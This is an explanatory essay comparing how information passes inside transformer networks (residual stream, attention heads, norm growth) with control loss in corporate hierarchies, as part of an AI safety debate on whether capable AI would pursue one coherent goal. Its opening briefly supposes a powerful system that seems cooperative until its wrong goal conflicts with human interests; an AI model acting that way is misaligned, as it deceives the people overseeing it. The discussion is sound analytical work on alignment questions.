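# Internal communication bandwidth in neural networks compared with human organizations

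## The claim that a network's parts communicate better than an organization's

Internal communication bandwidth is the amount of information that one part of a system can pass to another in a given time or step. In a human organization, the parts are people and departments, which communicate through speech, reports, meetings and chains of command. An artificial neural network is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training process sets through repeated small corrections. Its parts are groups of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. People who work on AI safety compare the two because they disagree about whether a highly capable network would pursue one consistent goal or keep acting on several goals that sometimes conflict, as companies and governments do.

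Whether a network's parts communicate better than an organization's affects which failures to prepare for. A powerful system that used all its ability to pursue one wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with human interests. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) compared the failures of an inconsistent system to industrial accidents, which do harm but give plenty of warning.

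### Shard theory and the single optimizer

Much of the case for several goals comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. The theory starts from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward center, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The person develops an inclination toward friendship that is active only in some situations. Pope and Turner call this kind of influence a shard.

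The LessWrong overview *Shard theory* applies the same mechanism to neural networks. When a group of components contributes to an action that earns a reward, training strengthens those components and makes similar inputs more likely to activate them. In a large network, these groups, or shards, might become sophisticated enough that an observer could usefully model them as negotiating with one another. The overview suggests that such bargaining could explain akrasia, in which people act against their own better judgment.

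People disagree about what happens to the shards as a network becomes more capable. Daniel Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described the alternatives as "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". An agent that optimizes a utility function scores every possible outcome on one scale and chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Those who expect a single optimizer often appeal to coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it had such a scale. An agent that violates the conditions can end up worse off by its own standards, so a capable one would have some reason to reduce its internal conflicts. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that capability has this effect. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behavior, and that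 the constraint should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

### Corporations and states as test cases

Organizations are an obvious source of evidence because they already do things that no single person can. Katja Grace used them this way in the AI Impacts essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She observed that large organizations clearly pursue goals, yet people "do not assume that they are coherent". Organizations also seek power, and other human groups have so far kept the resulting problems under control. A reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, pointed out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, so states are a better test of how dangerous a capable organization can be. This correction probably matters less to the question of whether organizations have coherent goals,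 since government ministries disagree at least as openly as corporate divisions do.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, describes how a company can fail to pursue a single goal even though everyone in it makes plans. An executive may pass up a financial gain for the company out of fear of personal legal liability. Directors and employees will not do everything possible to keep the company in business. Neither the company nor the people in it meet the conditions of the coherence theorems.

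Sohl-Dickstein tried to measure the pattern roughly. He recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning, some of whom listed 60 organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine learning models. Five raters then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. In each category, including institutions, the entries ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. His raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but poorly about coherence, and he noted that people may mistake a smarter entity's plans for incoherence when they cannot follow them.

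The ranking also doesn't separate conflicting goals from poor communication as causes of incoherence. In the discussion of a later critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter agreed that Google is more capable but less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. Another replied that the survey's wording combined at least two ideas. Sohl-Dickstein had asked his raters how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior, how well a consistent set of goals fits it, and how free it is of self-undermining behavior. But a company can undermine itself because its divisions want different things, or because they want the same thing and don't know what the others are doing. Better communication channels would clearly fix the lack of information, but it is much less clear that they would reduce the conflict between goals.

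Measurements on AI models leave the question open too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran language models on the same tasks many times over and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Since total error equals bias squared plus variance, they could define incoherence as a fraction:

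incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this fraction has little to do with goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent despite making hardly any errors, and a broken program that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The objection seems right, because the fraction measures how repeatable a model's mistakes are, and a repeatable mistake can come from a wrong goal or an ordinary gap in knowledge.

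### The bandwidth objection

Someone who expects a single optimizer can grant everything about companies and states and still deny that they are a good guide to neural networks. The reason lies in how the parts communicate:

1. People and departments exchange information through narrow channels, so each learns only a fraction of what the others know and intend.
2. For this reason the subunits of an organization act partly on their own, on local information and for local ends. That is how an organization can be capable without having a single goal.
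3. The parts of a neural network exchange information through far wider channels.
4. Nothing comparable therefore keeps a network's parts separate, and they should come to serve one set of goals.

Arbital comes close to this argument in an article that compares companies with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A company that needs more thinking has to hire more people, who must communicate "across verbal barriers". The AI could instead expand a single mind, and so solve problems that need "one BIG brain using high internal bandwidth".

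The claim is about solving problems, and the examples given with it fit that reading. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because the work can be divided. A company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010 could have done little better than to pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team that anyone in the world could join. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, adds that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity.

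Arbital offers high internal bandwidth as a reason an AI might outthink a company. It does not use bandwidth to argue that the AI would have a single goal, because the paperclip maximizer has one by definition. The article mentions perfect cooperation as a separate advantage, which the AI gets by running copies of itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the idea of merging in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or group. His example of a loosely integrated one is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. He wrote that if such a collective becomes steadily more integrated, it "may eventually become a unified intellect". MegaEarth's inhabitants could move in that direction by improving their technologies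 for communication and coordination.

This is the most direct statement of the link, but it is brief and hedged, and it concerns ability. Bostrom used it to explain how a collective could become what he called a quality superintelligence, a system that thinks better thoughts than humans can. He drew no conclusion about what the merged mind would want. The same chapter does discuss shared goals, but Bostrom, like Arbital, attributed them to copying. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists well-aligned goals among the things that digital minds could gain from duplication.

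### What a channel carries

According to the same summary, digital components communicate about two million times faster than neurons. That figure describes delay, and a channel with a short delay can still carry very little information.

Suppose a woman mails her brother a parcel of 400 pages of their mother's recipes each week. The bandwidth of this channel is 400 pages per week, and its delay is the three days that a parcel spends in the mail. If rain ruins 20 pages of each parcel, those pages are the loss. Half of the remaining 380 pages are in a shorthand that the brother cannot read, so his effective bandwidth, the information he can recover and use, is 190 pages per week. Learning the shorthand would double it with no change to the parcels. If his sister read him the recipes over the telephone instead, the delay would fall to a fraction of a second, but they would get through only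 a few recipes in an evening.

Organizations have trouble with all of these, including control loss, the share of a superior's intentions that is lost as orders pass down a hierarchy. Comparing a network with an organization requires knowing what the network's channels are.

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in small pieces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how a transformer works as communication between its components, and researchers still use that description.

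The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and keeps one list for every position in the text. The list has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is a running total to which the model's components add their results one after another, and it does no calculation itself. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando, 2025) treats the residual stream as the core information channel between layers.

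The lists pass through a sequence of processing stages called layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head copies selected information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In a sentence that begins "Anna lost her keys, so she", a head might bring information about Anna to the position of "she". The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel, and each handles a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

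The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. It consists of neurons, simple units that each respond to a pattern in the list of numbers. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts another pass.

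The way these parts communicate explains the appeal of the bandwidth objection. Whatever a component writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later one removes it, so an attention head in layer 40 can directly read what an MLP wrote in layer 3. Few people in a large company have such access to one another's work without relying on a manager's summary.

The opposing view is that networks have comparable limits. Elhage and colleagues expected the stream's bandwidth "to be in very high demand". In their example of a 50-layer transformer, every MLP has four neurons per stream dimension, so the layers up to layer 25 contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These neurons have to communicate with about as many again in the later layers. The researchers also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete what other layers have written, perhaps to free up room.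 Superposition partly relieves the crowding by packing more features into the stream than it has dimensions, but it causes some interference between them. Any exchange within a forward pass also has to fit into a fixed number of layers. And training can produce modules, groups of components that connect more strongly with one another than with the rest, somewhat as departments do.

It is hard to tell from the ratio alone how much this helps the opposing side. A hundred neurons per dimension means that many components share the channel, but the channel is not necessarily narrow compared with a weekly meeting. A meeting would also look crowded if its length were divided by the number of people whose work depends on it.

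### Integration and unification

If the channels inside a network turn out to be wide and the information arrives in usable form, this would establish integration, meaning that information held by one part reaches other parts and affects what they do. The objection concludes that the network is unified, meaning that its parts act for one consistent set of goals. Inferring unification from integration requires a further reason.

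Two lawyers negotiating for opposite sides may have read all the same documents, and each may adjust every offer to what the other has just said. Their goals remain opposed despite this much integration. Two copies of a program on unconnected computers, however, can work toward the same goal without exchanging anything.

Grace's essay for AI Impacts gives one reason to expect a connection. She wrote that when every part of a process takes the final goal into account, the choices along the way should suit that goal better. A part without information about the goal cannot take it into account, so integration removes an obstacle. Grace was comparing AI agents with humans who use AI tools, and she was unsure whether the advantage would matter much.

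Integration would not remove the obstacle that Arbital's executive faces. An executive may know exactly which decision would earn the company the most and still decide against it for fear of being personally prosecuted. More detailed reports would not change that decision. Some of the disunity in organizations therefore comes from conflicting interests that everyone involved understands, and to that extent the objection overstates the role of narrow channels.

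Shards could be in a similar position. Reinforcement might build up one shard that favors finishing a task quickly and another that favors checking the work, with both able to draw on everything the network has computed so far. They might settle into a stable compromise that looks from outside like a single goal, or they might keep favoring different actions, each with better information about when to do so. The outcome depends at least in part on what the training rewards, which can't be inferred from the width of the residual stream.

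## How information is lost inside organizations

In a company with 100,000 production workers, a machine operator might notice that a new glue doesn't set on cold mornings. Because head office buys the glue for every plant, the observation has to pass up through several levels of management before anyone can change the order, and an instruction has to pass back down to the people who use the glue. At every level, someone has to put the message into words and someone else has to understand it.

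### How much speech carries

Information theory measures the information in a message in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely than the other.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, with much the same content in every language. They multiplied two quantities:

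information rate = syllables per second × bits per syllable

The number of bits in a syllable depends on how hard the syllable is to predict. Coupé and colleagues estimated this from written texts, accounting for how much each syllable in a word helps predict the next. A syllable carries 4.8 bits on average in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. The French research organization CNRS, in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), compared this range to guessing among 32 possible syllables in one language and 256 in another. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, and the average rate across all the languages was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.

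Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, arrived at only a third of that for spontaneous conversation in English. They had a language model estimate the probability of each word, given up to 128 tokens of what the speakers had already said, which is more than half a minute of talk. The information in a word *w* that follows a context *C* is then

−log₂ p(*w* | *C*)

A word with a probability of one half carries one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. "Protein" is fairly rare and would surprise a listener who heard it alone, but it is much less surprising after someone has said that people need to eat more fish. In uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, the average was 4.04 bits per word, or 13 bits per second.

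Most of the difference between 39 and 13 comes from this context. Coupé and colleagues' method ignores everything before the current word, so it doesn't account for how earlier words help a listener predict the next one. Their speakers also read prepared texts, and the researchers left out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, whereas "uh", "um" and "like" made up 6% of the speech that Bergey and DeDeo analyzed. The lower figure is closer to what one colleague learns from another in conversation. It may still be too high, since people can also use gestures and shared experience to predict what comes next. It could also be too low if the language model predicts words better than a distracted listener does.

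At 13 bits per second, an hour of speech carries about 47,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could deliver that much in about half a millisecond. Inviting more people to a meeting doesn't raise the total, because only one person can usefully speak at a time.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, proposed a similar figure for human behavior in general, about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist copying a manuscript. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

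2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation counts only differences that change the result. As Jiang explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), hitting a different key conveys information because it changes the text, while hitting the same key slightly harder does not. Zheng and Meister's other examples range from about 5 bits per second for a champion memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Reading, at 28 to 45, is two to three times as fast as listening, which is one advantage of a written report. Because the rates vary so widely, the figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a precise limit.

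According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the estimate seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, where most of a person's information processing takes place. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Writing a report and following an instruction are deliberate, so the objection makes little difference to office work.

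These rates are tiny compared with those inside each person's head. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, and that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, as much as the whole person's behavior. Xie and Alanwar point out that two brains share no memory and can communicate only through one person's movements and the other's senses. The first step of the bandwidth objection, that people exchange information through narrow channels, therefore seems correct.

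People can still convey a lot at a low rate because, as Jiang notes, a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that both people already have. If the operator's supervisor has worked with glue for years, "it's the cold again" may be all he needs to hear. The purchasing director might need ten minutes of explanation to reach the same understanding. The effective bandwidth between two people depends heavily on how much knowledge they share, and people in distant parts of a large company often share little.

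### Loss along a chain

The operator can describe the problem to her supervisor in a minute or two, so the speed of speech hardly matters for a message this small. The supervisor and each person above him then have to pass it on until it reaches someone with the authority to act.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of transmission in the early twentieth century with a method called serial reproduction. One person hears a passage and repeats it to a second, who repeats that version to a third. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few repetitions, and that opinions and conclusions could turn into their opposites. In another test, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

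Participants often believed they had passed on everything important. This may be the most troubling result for an organization, since a manager who doesn't notice an error has no reason to check it. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes a 2014 paper by Roediger and colleagues, who found that errors became more likely as the chain gained links, both in their own experiments and in virtually every other one they could find that used Bartlett's method.

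People talking face to face have some protection against this loss. In Bergey and DeDeo's recordings, listeners said "yeah" or "mhm" every 23 seconds on average. These responses tended to follow a run of increasingly predictable words, and the speaker then moved on to less predictable material. Speaker and listener can adjust to each other this way only when they talk directly, so an operator who sees the supervisor nod still doesn't know what the purchasing director will eventually hear.

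The economist Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's results to explain why companies don't grow without limit. His model begins with the number of levels in a hierarchy:

n = log_s N + 1

Here N is the number of workers, and s is the span of control, the number of people who report to each manager. The model then assumes that each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what the superior intended. The fraction of the top manager's intentions that survives to the bottom is

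A = a^(n−1)

The exponent is n − 1 because a hierarchy with n levels has n − 1 links between them. With 100,000 workers and a span of 10, the glue company has six levels: one chief executive, then 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 managers, then the workers. If each subordinate carries out 90% of what the superior intended, then A = 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the control loss is 41%.

The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and small changes in it matter a great deal, especially in taller hierarchies:

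| Share carried out at each link (a) | Six levels | Eight levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 70% | 63% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 21% | 13% |

A company could shorten the chain by giving each manager more subordinates. With a span of 20, the formula gives 4.8 levels for the same workforce, and 67% of the chief executive's intentions survive if *a* stays at 0.9. But each manager would have half as much time for each subordinate. If *a* fell below about 0.87 as a result, less of what the chief executive intended would survive than before.

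The formula applies to intentions passed down the hierarchy. If reports lost as much on their way up, 59% of what the operator knew would reach the chief executive, and 59% of the resulting instruction would reach the shop floor. Multiplying the two gives about 35% for the round trip. This is only a rough guide, because the lost tenth of a report might be a trivial detail or a crucial word such as "cold".

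Williamson argued that organizations lose information through summarizing as well as through errors in repetition. A chief executive who is already fully occupied can't absorb everything from a new division as well as everything from the old ones, so adding the division means accepting less detail about every division. Managers below the chief executive have to summarize, and even an honest and competent summary leaves things out.

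He also stressed that control loss occurs even when subordinates have the same objectives as their superiors. It gets worse when their objectives differ, because people may then slant their reports on purpose. Some apparent conflicts over goals in an organization may therefore come from garbled information alone.

Control loss limits a company's size in the model because each new level increases wages more than output. A seventh level would give the glue company ten times as many workers but only nine times as much output, since each level multiplies output by a × s. Labor cost per unit therefore rises by about 11% with every level, until adding another would cost more than it earns.

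### Do the errors have to accumulate?

Marris and Mueller rejected this conclusion in 1980. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who disagree with them, describe their model as follows. The message that arrives at level L depends on the message at the level above it:

X_L = b × X_(L+1) + μ_L

The term μ_L is a new random error, and b determines how much of the earlier message carries over. Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could bring b below one. Earlier errors would then fade as new ones appeared, and an organization could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can achieve this, because a copy would have to be more faithful than the original.

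The reply is convincing if each person has only the previous person's version to work from. But if the purchasing director telephones the operator or reads the plant's test records, she gets information that didn't pass through the managers in between, and she can correct their mistakes. This monitoring takes time, so she can't do it for every report. How much errors accumulate in practice probably depends on how often people at the top bypass the hierarchy.

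Marris and Mueller also held that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, because a 10% loss at each link can only affect what is still intact. They are right, but the correction doesn't help Williamson's case, because his formula leaves 59% of the original after five links, while subtracting ten percentage points at each link would leave 50%.

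Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the long-run outlook is even worse than Williamson supposed. They simulated one superior and one completely honest and obedient subordinate. The superior needs good information both to give sensible orders and to know what to ask. A slightly garbled report leads her to ask a slightly worse question, which brings back a less relevant answer. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. Control also collapsed in the other two runs when the researchers extended them.

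This result depends on a single assumption. In an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and no collapse occurred. The collapse appeared only after the researchers made answer quality proportional to question quality raised to the power of 1.2, on the grounds that people distort a message more when it seems less realistic to them. Bartlett's experiments and later ones give some support for a relationship of this general shape, but not for the exponent of 1.2. The simulation makes a vicious circle plausible but doesn't show that one occurs in real companies.

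Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, looked for such effects in data on the 784 largest manufacturing firms in the United States in 1998. He tested several disadvantages of size that Williamson had proposed in later work, including the distortion of communication. He found the number of management levels for 386 of the firms, which had 7.9 levels on average and no more than ten. The number of employees explained about 75% of the variation in levels, so larger firms do have longer chains of command.

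Canbäck's statistical models were inconclusive about whether communication distortion from the longer chains harmed performance. They did link the other disadvantages, such as weak incentives and executives' isolation from the market, to poorer performance, especially slower growth.

Canbäck's measure may have been too crude to find an effect. He used the number of levels as a stand-in for distortion, and most of the firms were within one level of the average. A count of levels also can't distinguish a company whose managers communicate well from one whose managers don't. At eight levels, the model leaves 70% of the chief executive's intentions intact if a is 0.95 and 21% if it is 0.80. Canbäck wanted to measure how long a decision took after someone identified a problem, but he couldn't obtain the data. Williamson's mechanism therefore has good support from experiments with chains of volunteers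 but much weaker support from the performance of actual firms.

### The time it takes to listen

Email lets the operator skip the chain and write to every manager in the company at once. But if 1,000 managers each spend two minutes on her message, it takes more than 33 hours of their combined working time, and most of them can do nothing about glue.

*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) presents an economic model in which people need time to absorb the information others send them. They can reduce that time by specializing in one kind of information. It becomes efficient for several people to work together in a firm when the gains from specialization outweigh the time spent communicating.

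An engineer who reads reports about adhesives every week already knows the products, the usual faults and the vocabulary, so she can see at once what is new in the operator's message. Bergey and DeDeo's measurements suggest why this saves time, since words are less surprising to someone who has the context to predict them.

Bolton and Dewatripont also found that efficient networks are centralized, and that people delegate tasks to subordinates only when overloaded. A hierarchy can thus be a reasonable response to limited attention, even though information can be lost at every level, as Williamson described.

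Specialization hinders communication mainly between fields. An engineer's years of work with adhesives don't help her follow a memo about currency risk, and the treasurer who wrote it would struggle with her test results. As people get quicker at absorbing messages from their own field, it makes sense for them to exchange more of those and fewer messages with other fields, which naturally leads to departments.

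### Why departments run partly on their own

Herbert Simon, who studied both organizations and early artificial intelligence, gave a general description of systems divided in this way. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. He summarized the behavior of such systems in two propositions:

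1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room are about equally warm, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how temperatures change across the building.

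Simon expressed the same idea mathematically by arranging the rates of heat flow between all pairs of cubicles in a table, with cubicles from the same room next to one another. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or very small. Researchers who look for modules in neural networks search for a similar pattern in the connections between components.

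Simon compared departmental boundaries to the walls between rooms. He observed, without giving measurements, that most people in an organization deal regularly with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates, most of them close by in the structure.

At the glue company, everyone on the operator's production line may know about the problem by lunchtime, and the line can start warming the glue before use without asking anyone. This is an example of the short-run independence described in the first proposition. Head office sees only that the plant's share of defective products rose from 2% to 3% in January. It can use that figure to compare the plant with others, but not to trace the defects to glue or cold mornings, so it could hardly tell the line what to do. Narrow channels between departments therefore give each department some autonomy, because the people with the detailed information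 have to make the decision.

Besides narrow channels, another reason to divide an organization is that stable subunits limit the damage a failure can do, which would be useful even if communication between them were unlimited. Simon imagined two watchmakers who each build watches from 1,000 parts. One puts the parts together in a single sequence, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he answers the telephone. The other builds stable groups of about ten parts and combines those, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that if there were a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man added a part, the first would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

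Canbäck similarly found that, among the large manufacturers he studied, those with a multidivisional structure, in which each division runs its own business, performed better than those with a single centralized structure. This may be because autonomy made up for poor communication or because the divisions had clearer responsibilities, but his data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

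The rooms in Simon's building end up at the same temperature because nothing inside them produces heat. The walls only delay this. A department with its own budget, customers and targets is more like a room with its own heater. Better communication, like thinner walls, would bring its goals closer to those of other departments, but they could still differ for as long as it kept its own budget, customers and targets.

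## How the residual stream connects the parts of a network

In a transformer, later components can read an earlier component's original result from the residual stream. In a company where messages pass through managers, a glue operator's warning could reach the purchasing director only as one manager's version of another manager's version.

### One position, layer by layer

Suppose a model is processing "Anna lost her keys, so she" and has reached the last word. The residual stream at that position starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers for "she". Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads, followed by the output of its MLP.

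González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write a single step as

x_l = x_(l−1) + δ_l

and all the steps up to that point as

x_l = e + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_l

Here e is the embedding, x_l is the state after step l, and δ_l is what the heads or the MLP added at that step. GPT-3 has 96 layers with two steps each, so its final state is the sum of the embedding and 192 δ terms.

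In a stream of only three numbers, the embedding might be (2, 0, 1). If the heads write (0, 3, 0) and the MLP writes (1, 0, −1), the state becomes (3, 3, 0). The heads' 3 is still there after the MLP writes, but the MLP's −1 has cancelled the embedding's 1. A write stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so the layers in between don't have to process or repeat it.

The model converts the final state into a score for each possible next token, and these scores split up in the same way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each score is the sum of direct contributions from the embedding, every attention head and every MLP. A head in the first layer can therefore affect the choice of the next token without later layers processing its output. In the glue company, this would be like the operator's observation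 counting directly in the chief executive's decision.

Networks seem to use this ability to connect distant layers. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) found that strongly connected heads in the 12-layer GPT-2 small were typically five layers apart, compared with four for an average pair.

### Reading and writing in chosen directions

A sum of 192 writes would be of little use if a component couldn't pick out the ones it needs. It does this by means of directions, which are particular combinations of the stream's numbers. If an earlier component adds a signal of strength s in the direction w, and a later component reads in the direction r, then the later one receives

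s × (r · w)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If r and w are perpendicular, the result is zero and the write has no effect on the reader, whereas the signal arrives at full strength if they point the same way. In the three-number example, a component reading in the direction (0, 1, 0) would receive the 3 from the heads and nothing from the embedding or the MLP.

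An attention head reads and writes in a limited set of directions, called a subspace. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 numbers, and each head works with at most 64 directions at a time. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that the signals passing between particular heads can use far fewer directions than that.

They looked at how the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified the heads involved. One in layer 3 detects that a name has occurred twice. Several in layers 7 and 8 use this to signal which name to avoid, and one in layer 9 copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. To find out how these heads communicate, Merullo and colleagues started from a measure that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

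composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the table of weights the earlier head uses to write, W₂ is the table the later head uses to read, and the double bars stand for the overall size of the weights in a table. The score is zero if the later head reads from none of the directions in which the earlier head writes.

The scores for connections between whole heads were mostly noise. Merullo and colleagues then split each head into 64 components, each with one reading direction and one writing direction, and a few of these stood out clearly. In one layer 8 head, a single component's connection to the head in layer 9 scored five standard deviations above the average. The signal about which name to avoid took up one dimension of the stream, and the signal from layer 3 took up two.

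Removing the highest-scoring component from a head generally weakened the layer-9 head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%. Turning the signal up or down could switch the preference from one name to the other. The signal referred to the first or second name in the sentence, whatever the names were, so one bit would have been enough to carry it.

A channel this narrow can become crowded. In another test, the model read a list of objects, then a shuffled copy missing one object, and had to name that object. The same group of heads used a three-dimensional space for this, with a separate region for each place in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. When Merullo and colleagues manually moved the signal into a suitable region, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the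 unaltered model's accuracy on lists of four.

The heads had learned to communicate through only three of the stream's dimensions, so the other 765 didn't prevent these failures. The stream's width doesn't reveal this limit on effective bandwidth. It is uncertain how common such narrow channels are in current models. *Talking Heads* covered two small models, and its method didn't find an equally narrow channel for one of the three ways heads can connect.

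### Why early writes become a smaller share

In Williamson's model of a hierarchy, each link passes on only a fraction of the original message. The residual stream doesn't have to lose part of a message in this way. However, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) usually increases from layer to layer, so a write that stays the same size becomes a smaller part of the total.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) derives the growth from a standard identity:

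‖x + δ‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x · δ) + ‖δ‖²

The middle term depends on how closely the new write's direction matches the existing stream's. A write with 5% of the stream's norm lengthens the stream by 5% if the two align exactly, but by only about 0.1% if they are perpendicular. One reason to expect some alignment, given in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), is that every component computes its output from the stream itself.

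In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. The rate varies between models, and in a few of them the norm falls over some layers. At 4.5%, the relative size of an early write shrinks by a factor of 1/1.045, or 0.957, with every layer. If the same rate held throughout GPT-2 XL, this would leave

(1/1.045)^48 = 0.12

A write with 10% of the stream's norm at the beginning would have 1.2% at the end. The calculation has the same form as Williamson's:

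| | Multiplier per link | Links | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue company | 0.90 (illustrative) | 5 | 59% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.957 (measured) | 48 | 12% |

The network does better than the hierarchy at each link but worse overall, because it has many more links. A hierarchy would need about 20 links at 0.90 each to do as badly.

But the two percentages describe different kinds of loss. Williamson's lost intentions can't be recovered, whereas the early write is still in the stream and a later layer could amplify it. Its share has shrunk only because the rest of the sum has grown.

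A later component can therefore compensate by reading the early direction with larger weights. In GPT-2 XL, these weights would have to be about eight times as large at the last layer as at the first. This works well if other components have not written to that direction, since larger weights amplify their writes too. According to Wang, the later neurons of GPT-2 small are much better aligned with the embedding than the early ones, which may be another way of compensating.

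Components late in the network must write large results to have much effect, because the stream is already large when it reaches them. Current models rescale the stream to a standard size before each component reads it, so the component has no access to the original size. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that a layer can learn to write larger results, but can match the stream's size only on average. Its write will be too weak at some tokens and too strong at others. These larger late writes also make the stream's norm, or size, grow exponentially. The growth may be useful, since covering outdated information with something larger is easier than cancelling it exactly.

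Some developers now limit the growth of the sum. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the sum by the square root of the number of writes. This keeps the numbers manageable, but it shrinks all writes equally, so each write's share of the sum stays the same. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that changes the shares. Each layer reads a weighted average of the earlier writes and can give more weight to those that are useful for the current token. A layer could take half its input from layer 3 and almost nothing from layers 4 to 30, much as the purchasing director could telephone the operator and skip the managers' reports.

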